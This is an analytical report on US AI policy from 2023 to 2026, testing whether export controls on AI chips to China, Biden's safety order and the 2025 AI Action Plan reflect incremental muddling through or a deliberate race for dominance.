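# Muddling Through or Racing for Dominance: How to Read AI Policy from 2023 to 2026

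## The two readings and what each predicts

United States policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists mostly of executive orders, export rules, purchasing decisions and funding, with few statutes written for AI itself. Since 2023 the main disputes have been over who may buy the chips used to train and run AI systems, what duties AI developers owe the government, and whether states may pass their own AI laws. China comes up in all of them. Officials have said with growing force that the country is racing China to dominate the technology, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race".

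The main instrument against China is the export control, a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending specified goods, software or technology to specified foreign destinations or persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls and can grant licences. Since 2022 it has used the controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records for the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD, and announced the release in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

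According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four firms are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

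The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) pointed out. A day before the records were released, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) had reported that the company was no longer selling AI chips to China. The records are therefore poor evidence of how much computing power China gained, but good evidence of what Washington was willing to permit. The puzzle is why a government that declares a race for dominance has also licensed its rival to buy advanced chips.

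People have read this record in two ways. One reading is that the government has no strategy and deals with each problem as it arrives. The other, the race reading, is that the aim of staying ahead of China best explains US AI policy, whether or not anyone planned it as a whole. The licences can be made to fit either reading. Approving a quarter of what companies asked for could be the result of haggling, or it could be a deliberate limit, enough to keep Chinese firms buying American but too little to let them catch up. Choosing between the readings requires stating what each one rules out.

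### Muddling through as a method

Today "muddling through" is usually a complaint, but Charles Lindblom, the American political scientist who brought the phrase into the study of government, meant it largely as a defence of how officials work. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) asked the reader to imagine an administrator in charge of inflation policy. This official might begin by ranking every value that inflation touches, such as jobs for all, fair business profits, the safety of small savers and the avoidance of a stock market crash, and then work out how much of each value is worth how much of every other. Next, the official would list all possible policies, from abolishing prices and markets to removing all public controls, and compare them systematically using economic theory. Finally, the official would pick the policy that secures the most value.

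Or the official might try to keep prices level, take a few other goals into account, and disregard the rest. The official would then compare only a handful of policies, most of them close to the one already in force. Lindblom called the first procedure the rational-comprehensive or "root" method. He called the second, which is muddling through, the method of "successive limited comparisons", or "branch" method.

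*"Muddling Through"?*, a University of Utah teaching page, shows that Lindblom's two methods differ in how they handle goals as well as in how much analysis they require. Under the root method, officials settle their objectives first and then look for means. Under the branch method, they choose both at once, because people often discover how much of one good they would give up for another only when they have to choose a concrete policy. A good policy under the root method is the best means to an agreed end, while under the branch method it is one that people can agree on while still disagreeing about ends. A defence official and a trade official can sign the same chip licence for different reasons, and Lindblom would not consider that a defect in the licence.

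He argued that nobody can carry out the root method. *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, from Texas Politics at the University of Texas, summarises the objections. Officials cannot say in general whether a balanced budget matters more than school spending. They cannot separate means from ends, since highways and mass transit relieve congestion but some people also want them for their own sake. They cannot combine the preferences of citizens, legislators and private organisations into one ranking, and they have no time to study every option. The branch method requires none of this. It also lets officials move a short distance from existing policy, see what happened and correct it, which matters a good deal for a fast-moving technology. The Utah page therefore advises keeping future options open and building measures of success and review points into a programme.

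Later scholars have kept only part of the theory. In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) judged that Lindblom's critique of the comprehensive method had held up well. Bendor thought incrementalism no longer existed as a single recognisable approach to policy, but that its components survived: searching near the current policy, adapting by repeated trial, and drawing on many minds. *Assessing incrementalism* (2011) gives the theory only qualified support, partly because the theory assumed a national setting and a strong consensus on values, which globalisation and "culture wars" have since undone. Both criticisms apply to AI policy, because chip controls depend on how foreign governments and firms respond, and American politicians disagree about what AI regulation is for.

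Critics who say that Washington is "muddling through" on AI generally mean that its policy is a series of ad hoc reactions, large or small, with no consistent aim. This report calls that the directionless version. Lindblom's administrator, by contrast, has an aim (keeping prices level), stays close to existing policy and learns from the last step. An abrupt reversal with no new evidence behind it therefore counts against Lindblom's version, but it is what the directionless version predicts.

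### Strategy without a plan

The race reading also has a loose sense, in which "strategy" implies that somebody wrote one. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar at McGill University, objected to that implication. In *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978), he defined strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions", which allowed him to study what organisations did separately from what they intended. One of his cases was US policy in Vietnam. In his terms, a realized strategy is a consistent pattern in the decisions actually taken, whether or not anyone intended it.

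Most real strategies fall between a plan carried out exactly and a pattern nobody foresaw. *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) describes eight types across this range, two of which are relevant to Washington. In an umbrella strategy, leaders set broad limits and let others act within them. In a consensus strategy, people converge on a pattern by adjusting to one another, without any central intention. Consensus strategy is close to Lindblom's idea of good policy-making, so the two readings are not strict opposites. Officials who bargain over one small decision at a time could still produce a steady tilt against China. The readings differ on whether such a tilt exists and whether the rivalry with China explains it.

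Political scientists have had the same argument about states, using the term "grand strategy". Silove (2018), in *Beyond the buzzword*, found that scholars use the term for three things. "Grand plans" are deliberate, detailed plans that individuals devise. "Grand principles" are ideas that decision-makers consciously hold and use as a guide. "Grand behavior" is a pattern in what the state does. The AI Action Plan might be a grand plan, and "stay ahead of China" might be a grand principle, but the race reading in its minimal form requires only grand behavior.

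That makes it easy to assert and hard to check. The historian Alex Roland (2018), reviewing Silove's article in *Article Review 93*, raised the problem of equifinality, which means that different causes can lead to the same behaviour. He asked whether one can isolate the principle as the sole cause of what the state did. Cuts to AI regulation, for example, might result from rivalry with China, a general dislike of regulation, or lobbying. On Roland's account, Silove also allows that a grand strategy need not be coherent, since an incoherent one may simply be bad. That may be a sensible definition, but a test has to keep coherence among the race reading's predictions, because otherwise contradictory decisions would not count against that reading.

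The short record is another difficulty. In *Tracking Strategies*, Mintzberg usually followed organisations for three or four decades, and in one case for a century and a half. The record on AI since 2023 covers less than four years and two presidents, so any pattern in it may simply reflect who held office.

It would help to know what officials intended, but this is hard to establish. Bennett (2025), in *New writings on grand strategy*, criticises a history of great empires for inferring intention from actions when the decision-makers left no record of their thinking. American officials have made plenty of statements about AI and China, but these may be for show. *Best Practices in Grand Strategy Design* (2025) largely rejects the view that published strategies are mere messaging, because governments spend months on them, the most senior officials approve them, and a democratic leader who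 openly contradicts one will face questions. If the strategies are sincere, the chip licences need explaining. If they are mere messaging, talk of a race is weak evidence of officials' motives. Either way, what officials decided deserves more weight than what they published or said.

### Who holds each reading

Scott Wallsten, an economist, gives the clearest statement of the first reading in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*. He wrote it in March 2026, a week after the White House had sent Congress four pages of recommendations under the title National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. Wallsten found nothing in the framework on how to steer the development of AI itself. He argued that leaving development to the market would at least have been a coherent strategy, but the administration was constantly intervening. It tightened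 chip controls, then partly reversed them in return for a share of revenue. It renamed the AI Safety Institute, a government body for evaluating frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time), and turned it away from safety evaluation. The Defense Department designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Decisions on energy and data-centre permits were made separately. Different officials made these decisions under different pressures, and Wallsten concluded that the administration "has a collection of unrelated decisions".

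His evidence is strong against a grand plan but weaker against a pattern, because separate officials can push in one direction without a common framework. Most of his examples fit the race reading quite easily, since chip controls slow China down, while lighter evaluation and faster permits speed American firms up. The partial reversal on chips and the penalty for Anthropic are harder to fit. A government bent on staying ahead would need a good reason to hobble one of its own leading developers.

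An argument by the political scientist Richard Betts also gives a general reason to expect something like Wallsten's picture. As Bennett summarises it, democracy itself gets in the way of grand strategy. Leaders must put domestic issues first, they leave office often, and the separation of powers produces gridlock, so day-to-day crises take up their time. On that view, we should assume that any American policy is directionless until the record shows otherwise.

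The first evidence for the race reading is what officials said. An executive order of January 2025 presented existing AI safeguards as obstacles to "American technological leadership". At the Paris AI summit the following month, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Companies made similar statements, and OpenAI told the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) collects these statements and describes a belief he calls "Regulation Sacrifice", that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that since 2022 this belief has become a dominant paradigm of policy in both China and the United States. His main American example is the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives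 passed in May 2025, which did not become law although its supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it.

The Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only under three assumptions, and Abiri rejects each one. The first is that a lead will last, but he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows innovation, but he argues that clear rules often reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that racing without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. He argues that such a race spreads tools for disinformation and biological weapons and, in the longer run, leads to systems that nobody can control.

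One could accept all of this and still hold the race reading, because mistaken beliefs move governments too. Abiri's explanation of why the belief survives is a more serious problem for that reading. He writes that it serves powerful interests, since companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. If so, officials and firms may be using the race to justify deregulation that has other causes, and much the same deregulation might have happened without China. State AI laws can't show which explanation is right, because the race argument supports what the large AI companies already want. Chip exports are more informative because Nvidia wants to sell to China, and at least one form of the race argument would rule out those sales.

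### Two ways to win the same race

"Beating China" can mean two conflicting policies. In the denial version of the race reading, the United States wins by keeping advanced chips and models from China. In the market-share version, it wins by having the world, including China, depend on American chips and models. An export licence for Tencent is therefore a defeat in the denial version but a success in the market-share version.

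The administration has acted on both versions of the race reading in turn. In April 2025 it halted exports to China of the H20, a processor that Nvidia had designed to fit within US export limits, and three months later it assured the company that shipments could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Someone who holds the race reading loosely can explain the halt as an attempt to deny China chips and the resumption as a bid for market share. They could have explained the reverse order equally well, or a permanent ban, or free trade. If the reading can switch versions after the fact, it is compatible with any export policy, so its fit with the record is not evidence for it.

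A combined version could avoid this by stating its rule beforehand. The rule might be to allow sales of chips a generation or two behind the best and withhold the newest. Sales of the newest chips would then count against this version, as would a ban on older ones, such as the H20 halt. The rule must not come from the decisions that the race reading has to explain. The directionless version is also hard to test, since almost any decision can pass for an ad hoc response to something. Lindblom's version is the easiest to refute because it rules out large jumps.

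It also helps to check whether each reading includes a theory of victory, a military planning term for an end state that would count as winning and a plausible way to reach it from present means. "Staying ahead" is not yet an end state, because a competitor can lead indefinitely without reaching a point that counts as winning.

The denial version comes closest to supplying a theory of victory. Its goal is to keep China from having the computing power to build and run frontier models on a large scale, by controlling chips that China cannot yet make for itself. It does not specify how long the lead must last or what the United States would do with it, which is a serious gap if leads close as fast as Abiri reports. The goal of the market-share version is a world that builds on American technology. Sales bring software developers and customers, who take business away from competitors. But this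 route needs willing buyers and sellers at every stage, and the approvals of 2026 show that a licence alone does not bring about a sale. The version also does not explain what would keep customers loyal once they have good chips of their own. Muddling through supplies no theory of victory, and the directionless version excludes one by definition. Lindblom would have seen little need for one in muddling through, since officials can agree on the next step without agreeing on where it leads.

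### Four tests, and how much a decision proves

Neither reading specifies an end point, so we have to compare them by the choices each predicts. Four questions apply to every decision: which goal takes priority when goals conflict, what triggers a change, how large the change is, and whether agencies work toward the same goal.

| Test | Muddling through (Lindblom) | Directionless version | Race reading, denial version | Race reading, market-share version |
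|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which goal wins in a conflict? | No fixed winner; a trade-off that the parties can accept | Whichever has the strongest pressure behind it that week | Keeping chips and models from China, even at a cost to American sales | American sales and adoption abroad, even when China gains computing power |
| What triggers a change? | Visible results of the last policy, or a shift in what the parties will accept | A headline, a crisis or a lobbying visit, whatever the last policy achieved | Signs that China is catching up or getting round the controls | Signs that buyers are turning to non-American suppliers |
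| How large is the step? | Small, close to existing policy and easy to correct | Any size, in any direction | As large as the threat requires, towards tighter controls | As large as the market requires, towards looser controls |
| Do agencies pull the same way? | They disagree, bargain and settle | They contradict one another and nobody reconciles them | Yes, towards restriction | Yes, towards promotion of exports |

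Some cases can separate only some of the columns. Both versions of the race reading, denial and market share, predict support for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, because fewer rules would let American companies move faster. A fight over preemption can therefore help to decide between the race and muddling through, but not between denial and market share. Chip sales to China separate those two versions best. The size of the policy steps is the best guide to whether a government without a race strategy is muddling through in Lindblom's sense or merely drifting.

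A decision can also fit two readings and still favour one of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large loosening of chip controls within a year has a 10% chance if the muddling-through reading is right and a 40% chance if the race reading is right. If the loosening happens, it favours the race reading by four to one, which is 40 divided by 10, and a person's earlier odds should shift by that factor. Someone who began at even odds should move to four to one for the race reading, or 80%. Someone who began at three to one for muddling through should move to four to three for the race reading, or about 57%. If the year passes without a loosening, that favours muddling through, but only by one and a half to one, which is 90 divided by 60.

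The same arithmetic shows what is wrong with switching versions. Suppose the loosening has a 10% chance under the denial version and a 70% chance under the market-share version. A commentator who waits for the outcome and then picks the version that fits will credit the race reading with a 70% forecast if the loosening comes and a 90% forecast if it does not. Those add up to 160%, but the chances of the two outcomes must total 100%. Someone who could not choose between the versions would weight them equally, which gives a 40% chance of loosening and a 60% chance of none.

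Ratios from different decisions can be multiplied only if the decisions are independent. Two independent decisions at four to one each make sixteen to one. A rule that carries out an earlier announcement adds little evidence beyond the announcement, and several choices by the same few people in the same month may amount to one piece of evidence.

It is easier to explain a known outcome than to predict it. Anyone who has seen the licensing records will find it unsurprising that BIS approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, and can explain the approval on either reading, but few people can honestly reconstruct the odds they would have given in January 2025. The table reduces this problem by fixing each reading's predictions before the cases are considered, but anyone filling in such a table in late 2026 already knows how the cases turned out. Forecasts published before the decisions avoid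 this problem, so one that proved correct should count for more than several good explanations written afterward.

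## The Biden administration's safety order and chip controls, 2023 to January 2025

Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, gave the plainest statement of the aim of President Biden's chip policy three weeks before the first big rule appeared. Speaking on 16 September 2022, he said that the United States had long followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. In advanced logic and memory chips, he argued, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This meant that the limit on the chips China may buy would stay fixed instead of rising as American chips improved, so the gap would grow.

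Sullivan's speech came too late to count as a forecast of the first rule. In 2025 The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about the controls. It found that Biden had signed off on them by early 2022, and that officials had privately told Nvidia that August it would need licences for its two flagship AI chips, the A100 and the H100. The speech can still count as a forecast of what came later. Officials who wanted the largest possible lead would close gaps in the controls as they found them and never raise the limit.

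### The October 2022 limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) on 7 October 2022. The rule required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. The data rate mattered because developers train large models on many chips that must keep exchanging results.

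BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial. The same rule restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce such chips. BIS cited military uses, including nuclear weapons design, missile simulation and electronic warfare, as well as the surveillance of citizens. It also cited "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and defence industry, which made it hard to tell where a product would end up. This helps explain why the rule covered all of China and not just its armed forces.

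### Nvidia's redesign and the October 2023 rewrite

The control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a chip that exchanged data at less than 600 gigabytes per second was not covered, however fast it computed. Nvidia legally used this gap to design the A800 and H800, versions of its flagship chips modified for Chinese customers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that BIS thought such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

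On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate condition, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence for a data-centre chip. Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips in larger numbers. CSET's analysts think officials wanted to lower the limit to 1,600, but that would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is the processing score divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. A high density is a sign of an advanced chip.

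| Data-centre chip | What a sale to China required from late 2023 |
|---|---|
| Score of 4,800 or more, or score of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | A full licence, which BIS would usually refuse |
| Score from 2,400 to 4,800 with density from 1.6 to 5.92, or score of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice, after which the government had 25 days to clear the sale or demand a licence |
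| Anything below these limits | Nothing under the chip rule |

A hypothetical chip with a score of 4,000 and logic circuits covering 500 square millimetres has a density of 8 and needs a full licence. To get below 5.92 without losing performance, the designer would have to spread the same computing power over more than 676 square millimetres, and to avoid even the notice requirement, over more than 2,500. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) described the density limit as a way to "preempt future workarounds". The rules still left room for another workaround, because a chip with a score just under 2,400 and a density under 3.2 needed no permission. Nvidia soon offered China the H20, which had much less raw computing power but plenty of memory for running trained models.

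BIS also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could still rent time on them from cloud providers, a gap that CSET identified at the time.

### What the safety order required

On 30 October 2023, thirteen days after the rewrite of the chip controls, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its eight principles included safety testing, civil rights and support for workers. Most of the order assigned tasks to federal agencies, but one part imposed duties on the companies building the most powerful models. That part relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

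The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that it intended to. It defined this as a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model do harm.

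Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to reach the 10^26 threshold.

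The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release models. It required disclosure and paperwork, which a government that feared losing a race could readily accept. Part of the order even served the competition, by directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. The chip controls had left a gap that let foreign customers rent computing power from chips they could not buy, and the proposed rules would address it only by identifying some of those customers.

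Other parts of the order fit the race reading less well. Biden committed the government to promoting AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors". The sections on workers, privacy and discrimination would have made sense even if China had no AI industry.

### Leadership and safety in one memorandum

A year later Biden tried to join the two aims. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed on 24 October, set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security with safeguards, and to build international rules for it. Biden warned that without prompt action the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", and that the loss would erode safety and human rights worldwide. He was treating an American lead as a safety measure, and he also argued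 that keeping the lead required building the means to test AI for danger.

Anyone who accepts both arguments avoids choosing between safety and leadership, but the arguments don't settle what happens when testing would delay a product. In practice, testing stayed voluntary. The AI Safety Institute was to examine at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The steps to strengthen the industry were more forceful. Biden made bringing in skilled foreigners a national security priority and told his staff to speed up permits for data centres and their power supply. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, read the memorandum as evidence that the administration took the threat of losing the AI race seriously.

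President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Eleven months later he cited it at the start of the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he wrote of American "dominance across many domains".

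The chip rules remained in force because BIS had issued them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not under Biden's order. Safety policy was only loosely tied to competition policy, so the new president could end the reporting duties by revoking the order and leave the controls on China in place, which he did in his first week.

### A denial strategy, or one patch after another

The best evidence for a deliberate strategy is how early the work began. According to The Wire China, members of Biden's team had instructions to start on controls for chipmaking equipment even before he took office. Analysts who had proposed such controls at CSET and at a congressional commission on AI then joined the White House staff and turned their proposals into a plan. Biden asked them to keep the chip controls narrow, but he told them to "go for the jugular" in the broader technological competition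 with China. They wanted to act before Chinese companies could get H100s. The Netherlands and Japan, which also make chipmaking equipment, hesitated to join, so the United States went ahead alone. By the end of January 2023, both had agreed to follow.

Much of this account comes from former officials, who have reason to remember their work as well planned, but the numbers in the rules support it. *Back to the Future*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, calls the Biden policy "freeze-in-place" because it held down the level of chip that China could buy while American companies moved ahead. When BIS rewrote the rule in 2023, it kept the limit of 4,800 and added lower ones, whereas a sliding-scale policy would have meant raising the limit.

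Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* supports the view that the chip controls were a series of patches. The title refers to Sullivan's promise to restrict few technologies, but tightly. Triolo, a technology consultant, argues that the restrictions kept expanding because nobody had settled what counted as "advanced". For logic chips, the 2022 rule drew the line at the 16/14-nanometre generation of manufacturing, although leading producers had already reached 7 and 5. When Nvidia redesigned its chips, officials moved the line. He adds that the government never did a cost-benefit analysis of the 2022 controls, and that their supporters still cannot say what security the country gained in return.

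The last months of the Biden administration fit his description. In October 2024 news broke that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, might have unknowingly produced chips for Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions, and BIS responded by scrutinizing chip factories more closely. In December it restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. In January 2025, worried about purchases through third countries, officials rushed out the Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide controls on AI chip sales. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, told The Wire China that the rules needed constant updating because the information kept changing. Even Rhodium, which sees a strategy here, says the government was slow to close loopholes and gave China time to stockpile memory chips.

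Triolo's evidence shows that the controls were hard to define and perhaps not worthwhile, but not that they lacked an aim. Each major revision tightened them, apart from small concessions such as an exemption for consumer chips. Nvidia and the makers of chip equipment lobbied throughout, so a government that merely reacted to whoever pressed hardest would probably have loosened the controls at some point.

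The two accounts are compatible if officials pursued a fixed aim by making corrections as they went, much as Lindblom's administrator keeps prices level. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worked this way openly. It issued the 2022 rule as an "interim final rule", putting it into effect first and taking comments afterwards. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that BIS had expected some unintended effects and chose this form so that it could make changes. It adds that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. BIS received 43 comments on 78 topics and rewrote the chip limits after consulting industry advisers. CSET reported that the administration expected to update the rules every year. The missing cost-benefit analysis is also consistent with Lindblom's account.

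But unlike Lindblom's officials, who choose ends and means together, Biden's staff had their goal before they drafted a rule. The first rule was also a large change. Doug O'Laughlin, a semiconductor analyst, recalled the surprise of learning that American companies would not be selling AI chips to China at all, and called it "a strangling". The legal tools were more familiar. In 2020 the first Trump administration had used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, to cut Huawei off from TSMC. Biden's officials applied it to advanced chips for all of China.

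### The four tests

On chips, the administration put denying China the technology ahead of selling it. During the 2023 rewrite of the controls, the Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800. The three other agencies involved and the White House refused. The denial was far from complete: China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024, but Nvidia's sales there almost tripled in dollars. Little in this period fits the version of the race reading in which the United States competes for market share. The administration never faced a comparable choice over safety, because it asked developers for reports and voluntary testing and never told them to stop.

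*What triggered change?* The revisions of 2023 and 2024 mostly followed signs that China was getting around the controls, as both the denial version and Lindblom's version predict. Events partly explain the timing of the first rule. China held large military exercises after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and one former official said this created an "enabling environment" for the controls. The official denied that the controls were a response to the exercises, and the plan was already at least several months old. The safety order ended because a different president took office, not because anyone had found the reports harmful.

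The chip controls began with a large step and continued with corrections, so Lindblom's account of policymaking by small steps fits the later revisions better than the initial controls. It does not fit the revocation of the safety order at all. The race reading can explain the revocation as removing a burden on American companies, but the burden was light, and an incoming president's dislike of his predecessor's policies would explain it just as well.

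The agencies produced a single policy without agreeing on it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo pressed allies hard to match the American controls, yet in December 2024 she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". Her department had wanted a looser limit and lost, so the denial strategy depended on the White House being willing to overrule Commerce.

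## America's AI Action Plan and what was done with it

In Executive Order 14179, which replaced Biden's safety order, President Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI. The White House released that plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July 2025. Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Of all the documents from the period, it comes closest to a "grand plan" in Silove's sense, so it is the best guide to what officials thought winning would mean.

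### What winning meant

The three officials began by writing that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", they wrote, and will gain the economic and military benefits. Most of what follows depends on this premise. They compared the contest to the space race but did not name a goal equivalent to the Moon landing. In a quotation at the front of the plan, Trump called for the country to "achieve and maintain" its dominance.

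The premise that the largest ecosystem wins is more useful because it helps rank goals. If it is true, the number of people and governments building on American technology matters more than whether the best American model is slightly ahead of the best Chinese one. Officials wanted American chips, models and applications to become "the gold standard for AI worldwide". This goal is close to the market-share version of the race reading.

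The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, contains 58 of the 103 recommendations, which include removing regulations, supporting models that anyone can download and modify, and getting companies and government offices to use AI. Another 29 concern infrastructure, mainly data centres, chip factories, the electricity grid and the workers to build them. The remaining 16 cover diplomacy and security. Seven of these deal with export controls or with persuading allies to adopt them, and only one sets up a programme to promote exports. The number of recommendations is a poor guide to importance, however, because Trump turned the one on promoting exports into an executive order the day the plan was released.

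### China and the chip controls

The plan is about a race with China, but it names China in only three places: a proposal to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, a complaint that American energy capacity had stagnated while China built out its grid, and a passage on Chinese influence in international standards bodies. Elsewhere it refers to "rivals", "adversaries" and "countries of concern". These terms clearly included China, which Commerce Department regulations list as a foreign adversary. Washington was negotiating a trade truce with Beijing that summer, which may explain the indirect wording.

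The White House took a hard line on chips. It described denying adversaries access to advanced computing as a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security. It proposed using location features on chips to check that they were not in prohibited countries, and having the Commerce Department work with intelligence agencies to find smuggling routes. It also wanted new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, many of which existing rules did not cover. If allied countries sold China what American companies could not, it wanted the United States to respond with secondary tariffs or the foreign direct product rule, which Biden's officials had also used.

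All these proposals would tighten the controls, but none sets a limit on how powerful a chip China may buy. That limit was under debate in July 2025, when the administration told Nvidia it could resume sales of the H20.

The plan contains a rule for combining the two versions of the race reading. The United States would seek market share among friendly countries by selling its technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", which would otherwise turn to its rivals, and it would deny advanced computing to adversaries, including China. Officials published this rule before most of the decisions it can help judge, so they could not have fitted it to those decisions. By this rule, a licence to sell advanced chips to Tencent departs from the strategy, although someone could argue that a given chip is no longer "advanced", because the plan doesn't define the word.

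The word "dominance" also fits poorly with the alliance, since foreign governments have to decide whether they want to depend on a country that announces such an aim. In an annotated copy of the plan, an expert at CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, agreed that the United States should extend its lead but saw a tension in calling publicly for dominance.

### Goals from outside the race

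Some of the recommendations look like safety policy. Officials conceded that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and they proposed a research programme on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. They gave a military reason, which was that commanders can hardly rely on a system in combat if nobody can predict what it will do. The proposal therefore fits the reading of AI policy as a race for dominance. AEI, a conservative think tank, thought the recommendations modest given the risks.

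The plan's biosecurity proposal fits the idea of a race for dominance less well. Companies make DNA and similar molecules to order, and a customer could use them to build a dangerous pathogen. The plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it would enforce this requirement instead of relying on voluntary promises. This would be a new regulation on American laboratories, and its benefits would go to everyone, including China.

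The passages on workers respond to domestic worry about jobs. The White House put workers first among the plan's principles and promised that AI would complement their work, not replace it. It proposed retraining grants, tax-free AI courses, and a research centre to study AI's effects on jobs. Other items come from American cultural politics, such as removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to AI risk. Officials also wanted agencies to buy models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", which would reduce the choice of suppliers for a government trying to move quickly.

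This mixture is unsurprising given how the plan was written. The government asked the public for ideas and received more than 10,000 responses, and according to CSET, the plan incorporated many of them. CSET's analysts added that the plan focused on near-term actions and offered little long-term vision. The process resembles the one Lindblom described, in which people with different goals agree on next steps.

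Other critics were harsher. Montgomery and Siskind (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which favours a hard line on China, called the plan vague and in places contradictory. National Taxpayers Union's *The New US AI Action Plan's Missed Opportunity* makes a similar complaint from a free-market position, that the plan contained plenty of talk about dominance but too few concrete proposals.

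### What the agencies had done by August 2026

Kratsios expected the government to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed progress after thirteen months. As of 27 August 2026, the administration had completed 7 of the 103 recommendations, partly implemented 54, and had 9 in progress. The remaining 33 were "not publicly verifiable".

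When the White House released the plan, it announced "over 90" policy actions, a figure that Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025) and many other summaries repeated. The Wilson Center's count of 103 matches the number of bullet points under the plan's headings for recommended actions. One bullet point, on keeping national security tests of AI up to date, appears twice in identical words, so there are 102 different recommendations. The White House may have merged related items or rounded down.

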